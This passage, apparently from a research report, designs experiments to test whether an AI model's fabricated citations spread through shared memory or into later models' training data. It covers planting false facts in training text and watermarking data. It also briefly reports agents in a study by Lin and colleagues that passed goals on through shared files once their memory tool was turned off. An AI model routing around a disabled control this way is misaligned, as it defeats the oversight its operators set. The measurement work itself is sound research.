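Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came closer to realistic conditions by training models from scratch. They inserted texts such as invented biographies into ordinary web text and chose at random how often each appeared, from never to 256 times. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

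After training on only 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained most of the others. It did much worse when given only the person's name. For some test questions that researchers inserted into the training data with their answers, a single copy measurably raised accuracy. Models trained on reworded biographies instead of exact copies could also answer new kinds of questions about them. A model might therefore learn about an invented article as well from different people's descriptions of it as from copies of one page.

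The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens. If only the share of the text mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to

16 × (15 trillion / 100 billion) = 2,400

copies in 15 trillion. That figure is only a rough guide, because larger models need fewer copies, and today's largest models have far more than 8 billion weights.

When a page appears in training also matters. In tests with smaller models, Wei and colleagues found that texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no trace by the end. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to recover than those spread throughout. The false capitals did survive further training, but those models had been trained on 1,000 statements per country, and their further training was much shorter.

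In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) let a program adjust the number of repetitions during training rather than fixing it in advance. Every 1,000 steps, the program measured the probability the model assigned to certain facts about invented people and things, then added more or less text about them. At the end of training, a model with about 1.5 billion weights answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly. The text about them made up 26 million of the 210 billion training tokens, or about 0.012%.

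In the same training run, the researchers also inserted answers to test questions. Four repetitions raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. Much of the early effect faded as training continued.

No single number of repetitions separates the facts a model learns from those it doesn't. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures learning as a curve that rises with the number of encounters. The abrupt flips that Churina and colleagues observed can fit such a curve, because if each fact flips at a different point, the average over many facts still rises gradually.

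### One page or many

The evidence on repetition makes it unlikely that one essay would teach a large model about Hallworth and Idris. But a fabrication that a popular assistant produces often may not stay on one page. The number of times a later model reads it is roughly

E = u × p × w × k × r

Here u is the number of relevant questions people ask, and p is the probability that the assistant gives the fabrication. Of the answers that contain it, w is the share that someone publishes, k is the share of those published pages that end up in the training text, and r is the number of times the model is trained on each page.

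The last factor can exceed one, because developers may repeat text from sources they value. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models usually predicted Wikipedia and medical text best after training on it three or four times. A model might therefore train several times on a false reference in a medical article, like the one to bixonimania in *Cureus*.

Suppose that people ask 100,000 questions about light and recovery, that they publish 0.5% of the answers, that 5% of those pages reach the training text, and that the model reads each page three times. If the assistant cites Hallworth and Idris 60% of the time, then

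E = 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 3 = 45

If it cites them 1% of the time, E is less than one. Forty-five readings is more than the 16 that were enough in the smaller Hubble training set, but far fewer than the 2,400 needed under the simple adjustment for size. Later chat training could weaken the effect further. Among the small models that Graf and colleagues tested, such training removed more of a planted preference from the larger ones.

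A specialised model could be exposed to a fabrication much more often. Suppose a company has an assistant write 40,000 documents about rehabilitation and uses them to train a model for hospitals. If a tenth of the documents cite Hallworth and Idris, the training data will contain the reference in 4,000 different contexts. That is within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which Slocum and colleagues usually saw models begin to learn a false fact. Their documents were written to reinforce the fact, though, and a passing citation would probably teach it less well. Software that removes duplicates would not help much, because each document would word the claim differently.

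## How could an experiment show that a fabrication passes between sessions or users?

An experiment can distinguish transmission from recurrence by randomly choosing which fabrications a system may save. If a fabrication then returns more often in sessions that could read the saved text, saving it is the likely cause.

No published study appears to have tested a model's own inventions in memory this way. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tracked falsehoods that models had invented, but these came back through training. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked falsehoods through a memory shared by several agents, but the researchers wrote the falsehoods themselves.

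### Collecting fabrications

The experimenters first need false statements that nobody gave the model. They could ask an assistant a thousand ordinary questions on specialised subjects, each in a fresh session with memory and web search turned off, and save every transcript. The questions should not contain false premises or name invented works.

Atmakuru and Goyal's study suggests that an experimenter would have plenty of false statements to collect. They trained six open models on knowledge questions by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's whole response more likely if its final answer is right. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check the models' written reasoning against a source text or web pages. Between about 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement, depending on the model and the question set.

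They also had a comparison group of falsehoods about questions left out of training. A model's ability to pick out its own falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average when training had rewarded the responses that contained them, but by only 0.17 points for the comparison group. A memory experiment needs a similar comparison.

Each fabrication must be false and absent from the web, since a later session could otherwise get it from there. To check a reference such as Hallworth and Idris, two people could separately search library catalogues, the journal's archive and the open web. The experimenters should also keep their list of fabrications offline until they finish, because publishing it could put the fabrications on the web.

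Researchers can then measure the fabrication's baseline rate by asking a reworded question in, say, 100 fresh sessions. They can't count the session where they found the fabrication, because they chose it for containing the fabrication. Knowing the baseline in advance helps them plan the size of the experiment and identify falsehoods that the model already repeats so often that memory could barely raise the rate.

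### Randomising what enters memory

A typical memory system works from a transcript, so the experimenters can finish their checks before the system processes it. They then toss a coin to assign each transcript to the exposed or unexposed group. In the exposed group, the system processes the transcript and saves whatever it normally would. In the unexposed group, the experimenters prevent it from saving anything from that session. If an agent writes its own notes during a session, the experimenters can restart the saved session from its last turn, with note-taking either on or off.

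Some time later, the same user account opens a new session and asks a related question. The transmission effect is

T = (repeat rate in exposed sessions) − (repeat rate in unexposed sessions)

If 20% of exposed sessions and 12% of unexposed ones cite Hallworth and Idris, the transmission effect is 8 percentage points. The other 12 points are recurrence, which would have happened without memory.

A fabrication is equally likely to end up in either group, however convincing it is, whereas the agents in the study by Mao and colleagues chose which claims to save.

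But blocking all saving keeps more than the fabrication out of memory. The exposed account may also have a note that the student is writing about ward lighting, and that note could make the model more likely to invent the same article again. A third group can test for this by processing the same transcript with the false reference removed. Yang and colleagues' cleaned records served a similar purpose.

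T measures the effect of allowing a system to save, whether or not it does. To estimate the effect of a saved fabrication, divide T by the share of exposed accounts in which the system saved it. If that share is 40%, the effect is

8 / 0.4 = 20 percentage points

This assumes that permission to save affects the answer only through the false reference, so the third group is a better comparison here too.

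Li and colleagues found an extreme effect when a separate model answered questions using only the agents' shared memory. When the agents had saved nothing, the model declined to answer in all 1,551 tests. When the memory held one false claim and no competing truth, it stated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. An ordinary assistant can draw on other knowledge, so its baseline rate of stating the falsehood would be higher, and a saved falsehood would probably affect it less.

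If the transmission effect is close to zero, the experimenters can use the system's logs to find out why. They would compare the transcript with the saved records, as Chen and colleagues did, then check whether the later session retrieved the false record and whether the answer used it. The effect would be close to zero if the system never saved references or if the model ignored the saved ones, but these two cases call for different conclusions about safety.

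### How many sessions the test needs

A small experiment can easily miss a difference between 20% and 12%. The usual formula for the number of sessions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two repeat rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 20% and 12%,

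n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064 ≈ 326

The experiment would therefore need about 650 sessions in total. If memory raised the rate only from 12% to 16%, the experiment would need nearly 1,200 sessions in each group. Detecting an 8-point increase from a baseline of 60% would take about 560 sessions per group, because results vary more when the rate is near one half.

These sessions should cover many different fabrications. If all of them concerned Hallworth and Idris, the result would apply only to that article. The experimenters could also process each transcript twice, once with saving allowed and once without, so that both groups contain the same fabrications. This usually makes the comparison more precise than the formula assumes.

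A result of zero also has a margin of error. If none of 300 sessions repeats a fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true repeat rate were 1%, a test of 300 sessions would have about a 5% chance of finding no repeats. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million such sessions would produce 10,000 repeats.

### Testing whole workspaces

Most experiments assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) calls this assumption "no interference", and shared memory violates it. If the experimenters tossed a coin to decide whether to expose each employee, an unexposed employee could still get Hallworth and Idris from an exposed colleague's record.

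This would make the effect look smaller. Suppose that 30% of unexposed sessions read a colleague's record, and that this raises their repeat rate from 12% to 20%. The unexposed group's overall rate becomes

0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 20% = 14.4%

The measured effect falls from 8 points to 5.6, and the experiment needs about 710 sessions per group instead of 326.

The remedy is to randomise whole workspaces, each with its own memory. Medical researchers often do the same with schools or clinics. *Characteristics and practices of school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* notes that randomising groups limits contamination between those receiving different treatments. In each workspace, one member has a session containing a fabrication. The experimenters let the system save that session in the exposed workspaces and block the save in the unexposed ones. They then question 20 other members of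 each workspace, none of whom saw the original answer.

Members of a workspace are not independent, since they share a memory and often work on similar subjects. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation that lies between workspaces. It determines the design effect, the factor by which the sample must grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

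where m is the number of members tested in each workspace. With 20 members and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical ICCs of 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered at clinical sites or through teaching programmes. No comparable range exists for AI workspaces, so the table uses these values as a guide.

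| ICC | Design effect | Users per arm | Workspaces per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | about 390 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | about 635 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | about 945 | 48 |

Adding workspaces helps more than adding users to each one. With 100 users per workspace and an ICC of 0.05, the experiment would still need 20 workspaces per arm, and the number of users would rise to nearly 2,000.

Memory itself can create the correlation. Suppose that the system saves the fabrication in half of the exposed workspaces. Users repeat it 28% of the time in those workspaces and 12% of the time in the others, for an average of 20%. The ICC among exposed users is then

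(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04

If the system saves the fabrication in only a quarter of the workspaces, but users there repeat it 44% of the time, the average is still 20% and the ICC rises to 0.12. A pilot study should estimate the ICC before the main experiment. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* warns that the required sample is very sensitive to the ICC and that reliable estimates are hard to get. For rare outcomes or small samples, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests checking the sample size calculation by simulation or adding workspaces.

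A more elaborate, two-stage experiment can separate a fabrication's effect on the original user from its effect on colleagues. In the design described in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers randomly assign each group a treatment plan, then randomly select which members to treat under that plan. For example, some workspaces might allow no fabrications into memory, while others allow them from a quarter or half of their members.

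In a workspace of 20 people, each member's fabrication may or may not enter memory, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. No experiment could test them all, so researchers often assume that what matters is how many colleagues' fabrications entered memory, not whose they were. That assumption would fail if, for example, everyone relied on one librarian's records.

*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) offers another approach, which uses a single experiment. It defines a direct effect of a person's own treatment on their outcome and an indirect effect of other people's treatments on that outcome. For a shared memory, the indirect effect shows spread between users.

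### Removing the source and asking again

A transmission effect does not show how long a fabrication would last without its source. To measure that, experimenters can start with accounts that saved the fabrication, randomly choose what to delete, and repeat the question after set intervals, such as one day, one week and one month.

Researchers should test after a set number of later working sessions as well as after a set number of days, because an unused memory may not change at all, and each session gives the system a chance to copy or rewrite the record. They should run each test on a temporary copy of the memory so that the test questions cannot refresh the falsehood or add new records.

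Deleting the original record may not be enough, as Shang and colleagues' experiment with learned skills showed. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe one reason in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. An agent can relearn a faulty rule from its record of a task the rule influenced.

The same could happen to a false reference. An assistant might use its note about Hallworth and Idris to write an essay plan, then save a summary of the plan. If the user then deletes the note, the summary remains. Even if the user deletes both, the assistant could recreate the note by rereading the old conversation.

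The experiment therefore needs three groups of accounts. One keeps everything, one loses only the original note, and one loses the note and everything derived from it, including passages in old conversations. Suppose that after a month these groups repeat the reference at rates of 20%, 17% and 12%, and that the unexposed rate is also 12%. Deleting the note then removed 3 of the 8 percentage points of the transmission effect, and deleting the derived text removed the other 5. If the rate stayed above 12% after the full removal, the experimenters would have to look for a missed copy, such as a cached answer.

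To find derived records, the system must log which stored text each session read. Wang and colleagues attach this information to every work record and keep it even after the source is gone. The log shows which records could have influenced a session, but not which ones did, so deleting every record that might be derived would also remove some harmless material.

Deleting a memory record can itself change an agent's performance. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct version of one record, a corrupted version or no such record, with everything else unchanged. On one measure of success, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% without it. The score without it was only modestly better than with the corrupted version. An invented article has no correct version, but the note that mentions it may also contain useful facts. Another group should therefore lose a harmless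 record of similar length, to show the effect of deletion alone.

Because the promoter's articles stayed online, the withdrawal test by Yu and colleagues could not show what happens once the source is gone.

### The reproduction number

A saved fabrication can lead to further copies if the sessions that read it save it again. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new records that each record leads to:

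R = n × w

Here n is the number of later sessions that read the record, and w is the chance that each one writes the falsehood back. If five sessions read a record and each has a 0.15 chance of writing it back, then

R = 5 × 0.15 = 0.75

Each record leads to less than one new record on average, so the chain eventually ends. Counting the original session, the expected number of sessions that write the fabrication is

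1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

Most chains would be shorter than a few long ones might suggest. There is about a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that none of the first five readers writes the falsehood back, in which case the chain stops at the original session.

With ten readers, R is 1.5 and the chain can grow, although it may still die out early. Rovira (2026), in *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation*, uses the same calculation for rumours among people, with contacts in place of readers. The chance s that a chain dies out is the smallest solution of

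s = (1 − w + w × s)ⁿ

For ten readers and w = 0.15, s is about 0.37, so more than a third of such chains would end by themselves. The rest would keep growing as long as the assumptions held.

The calculation assumes that every record has the same number of readers, that every reader has the same chance of writing it back, that readers act independently, and that there are always new sessions to reach. In a real workspace, the same 20 people may read several copies, and a system that retrieves only five records per question may leave out some copies when it retrieves others. Both would slow the growth.

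Differences between fabrications can have the opposite effect. Suppose the model writes half of its fabrications back 30% of the time and never writes back the other half. The average is still 0.15, so with five readers the overall R is 0.75. But R is 1.5 for the fabrications the model writes back, and those could spread. The experimenters should therefore estimate R separately for different kinds of fabrication.

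*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies an epidemic model to agent failures, lists repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure among the factors that can shift the threshold. It concludes that R has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be read from a benchmark that tests a single step. The threshold may not be relevant in every system. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studied whether a preference, such as one for long answers, reached later agents through stored examples, and found that this does not happen in every agent system.

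Some sessions would have saved the falsehood even without the record, because the model can invent the same article again. If 15% of sessions that could read the record save the falsehood, and 3% of sessions that could not read it also save it, reading accounts for only 12 percentage points. R is then 5 × 0.12 = 0.6, and the expected chain length falls from 4 sessions to 2.5.

Estimates of R need large samples. Suppose 50 records have 250 readers, who write the falsehood back 38 times. The estimate of w is 15.2%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 20%. With five readers per record, the range for R is about 0.54 to 0.98. This barely rules out growth, and allowing for similarities within workspaces would widen the range.

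Jamshidi's reproduction numbers do not provide this evidence, because they add up modelled chances that one agent adopts another's claim instead of counting new copies. For undefended agents under attack, Jamshidi reports 0.86 when the agents are connected in a ring, 1.13 when every agent is connected to every other, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents. In runs without an attack, hallucinations declined slightly over the five rounds, so there is little reason to expect unprompted fabrications to grow in that system.

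An experiment needs a rule for what counts as a copy of a fabrication. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas in one of six coding agents and examined whether the others took them up. They judged this from each agent's final memory file, because judging whole transcripts or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisy results, and they counted only files that clearly advocated the idea. They also warned the agents that their context would be wiped and gave them a last chance to write, which probably made them save more. An experiment on ordinary fabrications should leave out that prompt unless the product being tested uses one.

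Repeating a stored claim is also different from saving a new false one. Li and colleagues ran some tests in which agents could not read the shared memory. In those tests, Claude Opus 5 agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims saved over 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. Reading the memory had mostly increased agreement, while the false claims came from source texts the researchers supplied.

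A saved note, like a false web page, can mislead its readers even if R is zero. It gains readers for as long as it stays in memory, so any estimate of R should state the period it covers.

### Threats to validity in deployed systems

The exposed and unexposed arms of an experiment may share memory, since workspaces that look separate can use the same cache or search index. To check this, the experimenters can save a harmless, unique phrase in each exposed workspace and look for it in the unexposed ones. Although the phrase is a planted claim, it tests only whether the workspaces are separate.

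Turning off memory may also fail to stop a fabrication from spreading. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents were told to pursue certain goals. When their memory tool was turned off, some passed the goals on through shared files instead. An unexposed workspace therefore needs its own files as well as its own memory. If a file carries the fabrication into both groups, the transmission effect will look too small.

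Users' replies can also help a fabrication persist. Lin and colleagues also report that agents mention personal details from memory, and that users' replies can then strengthen the stored profile. A simulated user in the experiment should follow a fixed script that never confirms or repeats the false reference, because otherwise the fabrication becomes a claim that the user has supplied.

Simulated users also avoid an ethical problem. Once the experimenters have found that a reference is false, they should not leave it in the memory of someone who might rely on it for medical work. But simulated users are less realistic, because real users decide what to ask next and may notice the error.

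A company may change its model during the experiment without announcing it. Suppose an update lowers the share of exposed sessions that repeat the fabrication from 20% to 14%, and the share of unexposed sessions that do so from 12% to 6%. Someone who tested only exposed sessions would conclude that the fabrication was fading from memory, although the difference between the groups, which measures transmission, is still 8 percentage points. The experimenters should question both groups on the same days, in random order, throughout the study. They should also repeat a fixed set of unrelated questions to detect model updates.

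Experimenters have more control over models they run themselves. Li and colleagues fixed the exact versions of three open models, but they had to reach Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's service, so they saved every response. Others can use the saved responses to check the grading, but not to restore an old version of the model.

Errors by automated graders can shrink the measured effect. Suppose a grader detects 90% of real repeats but also marks 5% of other answers as repeats. True repeat rates of 20% in the exposed group and 12% in the unexposed group would then appear as 22% and 15.2%. The measured effect would fall from 8 points to 6.8, and the experiment would need about 510 sessions per group.

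Grading errors that are more common in one group are more serious because they can make an effect appear where none exists. For example, an exposed answer may contain the words "according to your notes", which could prompt a grader to look harder for a match. Graders should not know which group an answer came from, and the experimenters should remove such phrases where they can. People should also grade a sample from each group to see whether the error rates differ.

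An answer such as "I could not find an article by Hallworth and Idris" should not count as a repeat. An invented article with the same authors and finding but a different year is harder to classify, so the experimenters should decide whether it counts before they see any results.

Using a model to grade answers also cannot replace random assignment. Ha and colleagues asked a model whether a wrong answer could be traced to retrieved text, and told it to say yes even if the connection was weak. This can help locate errors in a memory system, but it would be too lenient as a test of transmission, because an answer can resemble a stored note even if the tested model would have invented it without the note.

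Test questions can give the falsehood away. Atmakuru and Goyal measured recall with multiple-choice questions that listed the false statement among the options. The answers were easy to score, and changes over time were still informative because the options stayed the same. But Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a falsehood from a list will not necessarily produce it in free writing. They also tracked the probability that the model would write the falsehood itself, which rose sharply after the relevant training step.

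In a memory experiment, a question that names Hallworth and Idris could raise the repeat rate in both groups so much that a difference between them would be hard to detect. It could also help the system find a record that an ordinary question would miss. The main test should therefore be an open question or a task such as drafting the lighting schedule. Questions that name the article can come last, in separate sessions, to show whether the system still holds a record that it did not use in the main test.

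## How could an experiment show that a fabrication reaches a later model?

Even with web search turned off, a later model may repeat a fabrication either because it learned it in training or because it came up with it independently. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know how the same model would have answered if its training data hadn't included the text containing the fabrication.

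Outsiders cannot show that a fabrication reached a closed commercial model, because they don't know what its training text contained and can't afford to retrain it without the page in question. A common method, the membership inference attack, guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) reject it as proof in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, because these same limits prevent anyone from calculating how often it would guess wrong on a closed model. Questioning a closed model can't prove that a text was absent either, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes. Even on the Pythia models, whose training text is known so that guesses can be checked, membership inference attacks barely beat random guessing, according to a review in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

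### Randomising facts within one training run

Researchers who control the training can avoid this problem by choosing at random which fabrications the model reads. Suppose they collect 200 fabrications from an earlier model, check that each is false and absent from the web, put 100 into the training text and hold out the rest. All pages that mention the same invented article must go in or stay out together. The researchers also have to search the rest of the training text for other copies of the fabrications. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched their inserted texts, less than 0.002% of the total.

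After training, the researchers ask open questions related to all 200 fabrications, with web search off. Suppose the model repeats 30 of the 100 inserted fabrications and 4 of the 100 held-out ones. The effect is 30% − 4% = 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

26 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) × 100 ≈ 26 ± 10

or about 16 to 36 points. The 4% is the baseline rate, since the model had no text from which to learn the held-out fabrications.

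One training run is enough because the held-out fabrications show how the same model responds to claims it was not trained on. Privacy researchers use the same approach to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. They insert many test examples, called canaries, and check which ones seem to have influenced the model. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) credits Steinke and colleagues (2023) with the first method that needed only one training run. Earlier methods required training many models that differed by a single example.

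The approach works only if inserting one item has little effect on the others, a condition that *Detectability without Interference* (2026) sets for canaries. Fabrications could violate this condition. A model that reads 100 references to made-up rehabilitation research might become more likely to invent such references in general, including some of those held out, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, training on some questions from the WinoGrande language benchmark made models less accurate on the questions they had not seen.

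Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to check for such interference before the main run. They briefly train a partly trained model on text that includes about 1% data from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the other experiments. When they did this with benchmarks, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such effects among the ten experiments they planned to combine.

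Researchers could also train a second model on none of the 200 fabrications. If it too repeats 4% of the held-out group, the inserted fabrications probably did not affect how often the first model repeated the held-out ones.

### Why one run says little about the next

The interval of 16 to 36 points reflects chance differences between fabrications but not differences between training runs, such as the amount of other text, its order, or the chat training that follows. The experiment can therefore show that training on fabrications made this model repeat them, but not how large the effect would be in a company's next model.

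Suppose researchers train three models and find effects of 26, 14 and 35 points, an average of 25. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the average effect across runs is about −1 to 51 points, even though each run showed a clear effect on its own. Adding more fabrications to each run would do little to narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the runs.

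### Doses, true statements and indirect questions

Fabrications differ in how often they appear on the web, so the experiment should randomly assign each one a number of copies, as Wei and colleagues did. They assigned fewer texts to the higher counts to limit repeated material. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts, which appeared between 1 and 128 times. The researchers first removed excerpts that a separate model seemed to have already learned, then balanced the groups by how predictable the rest were to that model.

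This balancing is especially useful for fabrications, because an earlier model's inventions may already be plausible to a later model before it is trained on them. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models almost never completed invented documents word for word before training, or held-out ones afterwards. An experiment with real fabrications will probably start from a higher baseline than that.

Varying the dose also requires more fabrications. If the researchers divide the 200 into five groups of 40, a 26-point difference between two groups has an interval of about 11 to 41 points. To keep the original precision at every dose, they would need 500 fabrications.

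The experiment should also include matched true statements. For each invented article, the researchers could find a real one on a similar subject that is absent from the rest of the training text, and assign it at random in the same way. If training raises repetition by 26 points for the false statements and 27 for the true ones, the model learns both about equally well. If the increases are 10 and 27 points, the model learns the false ones less readily. Without the true statements, a small effect could mean that the model learns little from rare text of any kind.

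Some questions should require the false fact without stating it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tested invented knowledge with its original wording, with a paraphrase, and with questions that combined several facts while avoiding the original words. For Hallworth and Idris, the lighting schedule would be the third kind of test. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) recommends that auditors distinguish whether a model is copying from the prompt, following a cue in the prompt, or retrieving something from its training.

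The direction of a question can also change the result. Wei and colleagues inserted dialogues between people with random usernames. When they gave the 8-billion-weight model a username and ten possible personas, it did little better than guessing. When they gave it a persona and ten usernames, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time for dialogues that had appeared 64 times. A model might similarly be unable to describe what Hallworth and Idris found, but still name them when a user asks who has studied dim rooms after surgery.

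Researchers may be able to detect an effect with fewer copies of a text if they can see the model's probabilities. For inserted Wikipedia passages, the effect on the probabilities was significant after 4 copies, but the effect on the model's ability to continue the passages word for word was significant only after 16.

### Comparing models from before and after publication

Outsiders can't choose what enters a company's training text, but they can use publication dates. Suppose the essay citing Hallworth and Idris went online in March 2025. An investigator could question a model whose training text ends before then and a later model from the same company, both with web search off. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) used the training cutoffs of GPT models in a similar way to study whether the models had already seen certain programming problems.

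A newer model may also be more likely to invent the same article for reasons unrelated to publication. The investigator can measure this effect by also asking both models about comparable fabrications that nobody has published, and then subtract it. If the repeat rate rises from 5% to 17% for published fabrications and from 5% to 11% for unpublished ones, publication accounts for 6 points of the 12-point rise.

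This calculation assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may be wrong if people mostly publish the fabrications that models produce most often, since a newer model may also be especially likely to reinvent those. Choosing at random which fabrications to publish would solve this problem, but the investigator would have to spread falsehoods.

Official training cutoffs are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a company may have collected some websites long before the cutoff, and that OpenAI has acknowledged using some later data. The earlier model's cutoff should therefore fall well before publication, and the later model's should fall well after it.

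Zhang and colleagues raise another objection, which matters less here. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and a company removed every excerpt from her books before training a model. "Harry Potter" would still be more familiar to the model than a name she had rejected, because many other web pages mention him. This is a serious flaw for an author trying to prove that a company used a book. But if the student's essay leads a blogger to cite Hallworth and Idris, and a model learns about them from the blog, the fabrication has still reached the model. The comparison measures the effect of publishing a fabrication, including any copies that follow.

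### Searching open training text

Some developers publish their models' training text, so outsiders can search it for a fabrication. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that traces a model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text. If a model cites Hallworth and Idris with web search off, and a thorough search of all its training text finds no mention of them, the model almost certainly invented the reference itself.

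A match is harder to interpret, because the model might have produced the same words without that page. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that an open model, OLMo-2-1B, scored 4.3 percentage points higher on test questions that had exact matches in its training data. That gap could be partly because questions that people often copy online are easier.

Even a long word-for-word match does not prove that the model read the same text. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment, their model completed, word for word, 74.4% of passages that it had never seen in that exact form. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* warns that when a model seems to have memorised a text after one reading, it has often reconstructed a template or common pattern. A journal reference follows such a template, so an investigator who finds a match still needs to know how often a model would produce the same reference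 without having read it.

### Markers in published text

Outsiders can also put a unique marker in a page before publishing it, then check whether later models can reproduce the marker. The simplest version is a canary string, a random code placed in a test set so that developers can find the set and leave it out of training. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this protects the test set only if developers look for the code and exclude the data containing it.

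A model that reproduces the code must have got it from somewhere, but not necessarily from the test set. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 can reliably output the canary string of BIG-bench, a test collection, and concludes that Google probably trained it on benchmark data. A commenter on another post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, claims direct knowledge of Gemini and says that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the string is present. If so, the model may have learned the string from pages that only discuss it.

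Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a marker at random from a fixed set, which makes it possible to calculate the chance of a false alarm. The investigator publishes one marker, then ranks the whole set by how probable the later model finds each one. If the model never learned from the published marker, each marker in the set is equally likely to have been the published one. The chance that it ranks among the top k is therefore

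P(false alarm) ≤ k / N

where N is the number of markers in the set. With 1,000 possible markers, a published one that ranks in the top 10 has at most a 1% chance of doing so by luck. The marker must look meaningless, so that nobody copies it or writes about it.

Ranking markers requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also shows only whether the model was trained on a marked text. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) uses specially written passages to help authors detect such use of their work. More recent methods hide the marker in the wording or content of the text.

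In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a model reword each document several times, with a slightly different bias in word choice each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the published versions are consistently more predictable to a later model than the private ones, that model was probably trained on them.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) choose 250 random word pairs and edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They later ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check whether it also tends to use those words together.

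Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a false fact as the marker in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. They invented a dessert called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They then asked the trained model about each detail.

| Study | Access to the model | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Token probabilities | Four test sets, each under 0.001% of 6.7 billion tokens and read once | Detected all four |
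| Huang and colleagues | Written answers | A marked dataset alone, read three times | Detected in 58 of 60 runs; two older methods managed 36 and 10 |
| Cui and colleagues | Written answers | 1,000 documents about the pie, added to 100 million tokens | 76.5% of details correct |

These results don't show that an outsider could detect one essay in a commercial model. Rastogi and colleagues combined evidence from every question in a test set, whereas the essay is a single document. They found no false alarms in their own checks, but Huang and colleagues found that the method can produce false alarms more often than its stated rate. The 58 detections by Huang and colleagues came from fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training, so they don't show whether the signal would survive pretraining on trillions of tokens.

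The pie is the closest of these markers to a fabrication, because the test uses ordinary questions about a false fact. Cui and colleagues had a model list 50 options for each detail. If they choose each of the four details at random from such a list, the number of possible pies is

50⁴ = 6,250,000

so a model that has never read about the pie is very unlikely to name all four correctly. The signal also survived a further round of training on trivia questions. But few outsiders could publish 1,000 documents about one invented fact, and a far larger training set would probably require many more.

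A negative result is weak evidence that a fabrication did not reach the model, especially if the page appeared only once in the training data. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, a standard membership test could not detect ordinary texts that had appeared once. Canaries made with rare tokens worked better. Random noise added to the model's numerical input worked best, but only someone who controls the training can add it.

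### The ethics of publishing falsehoods

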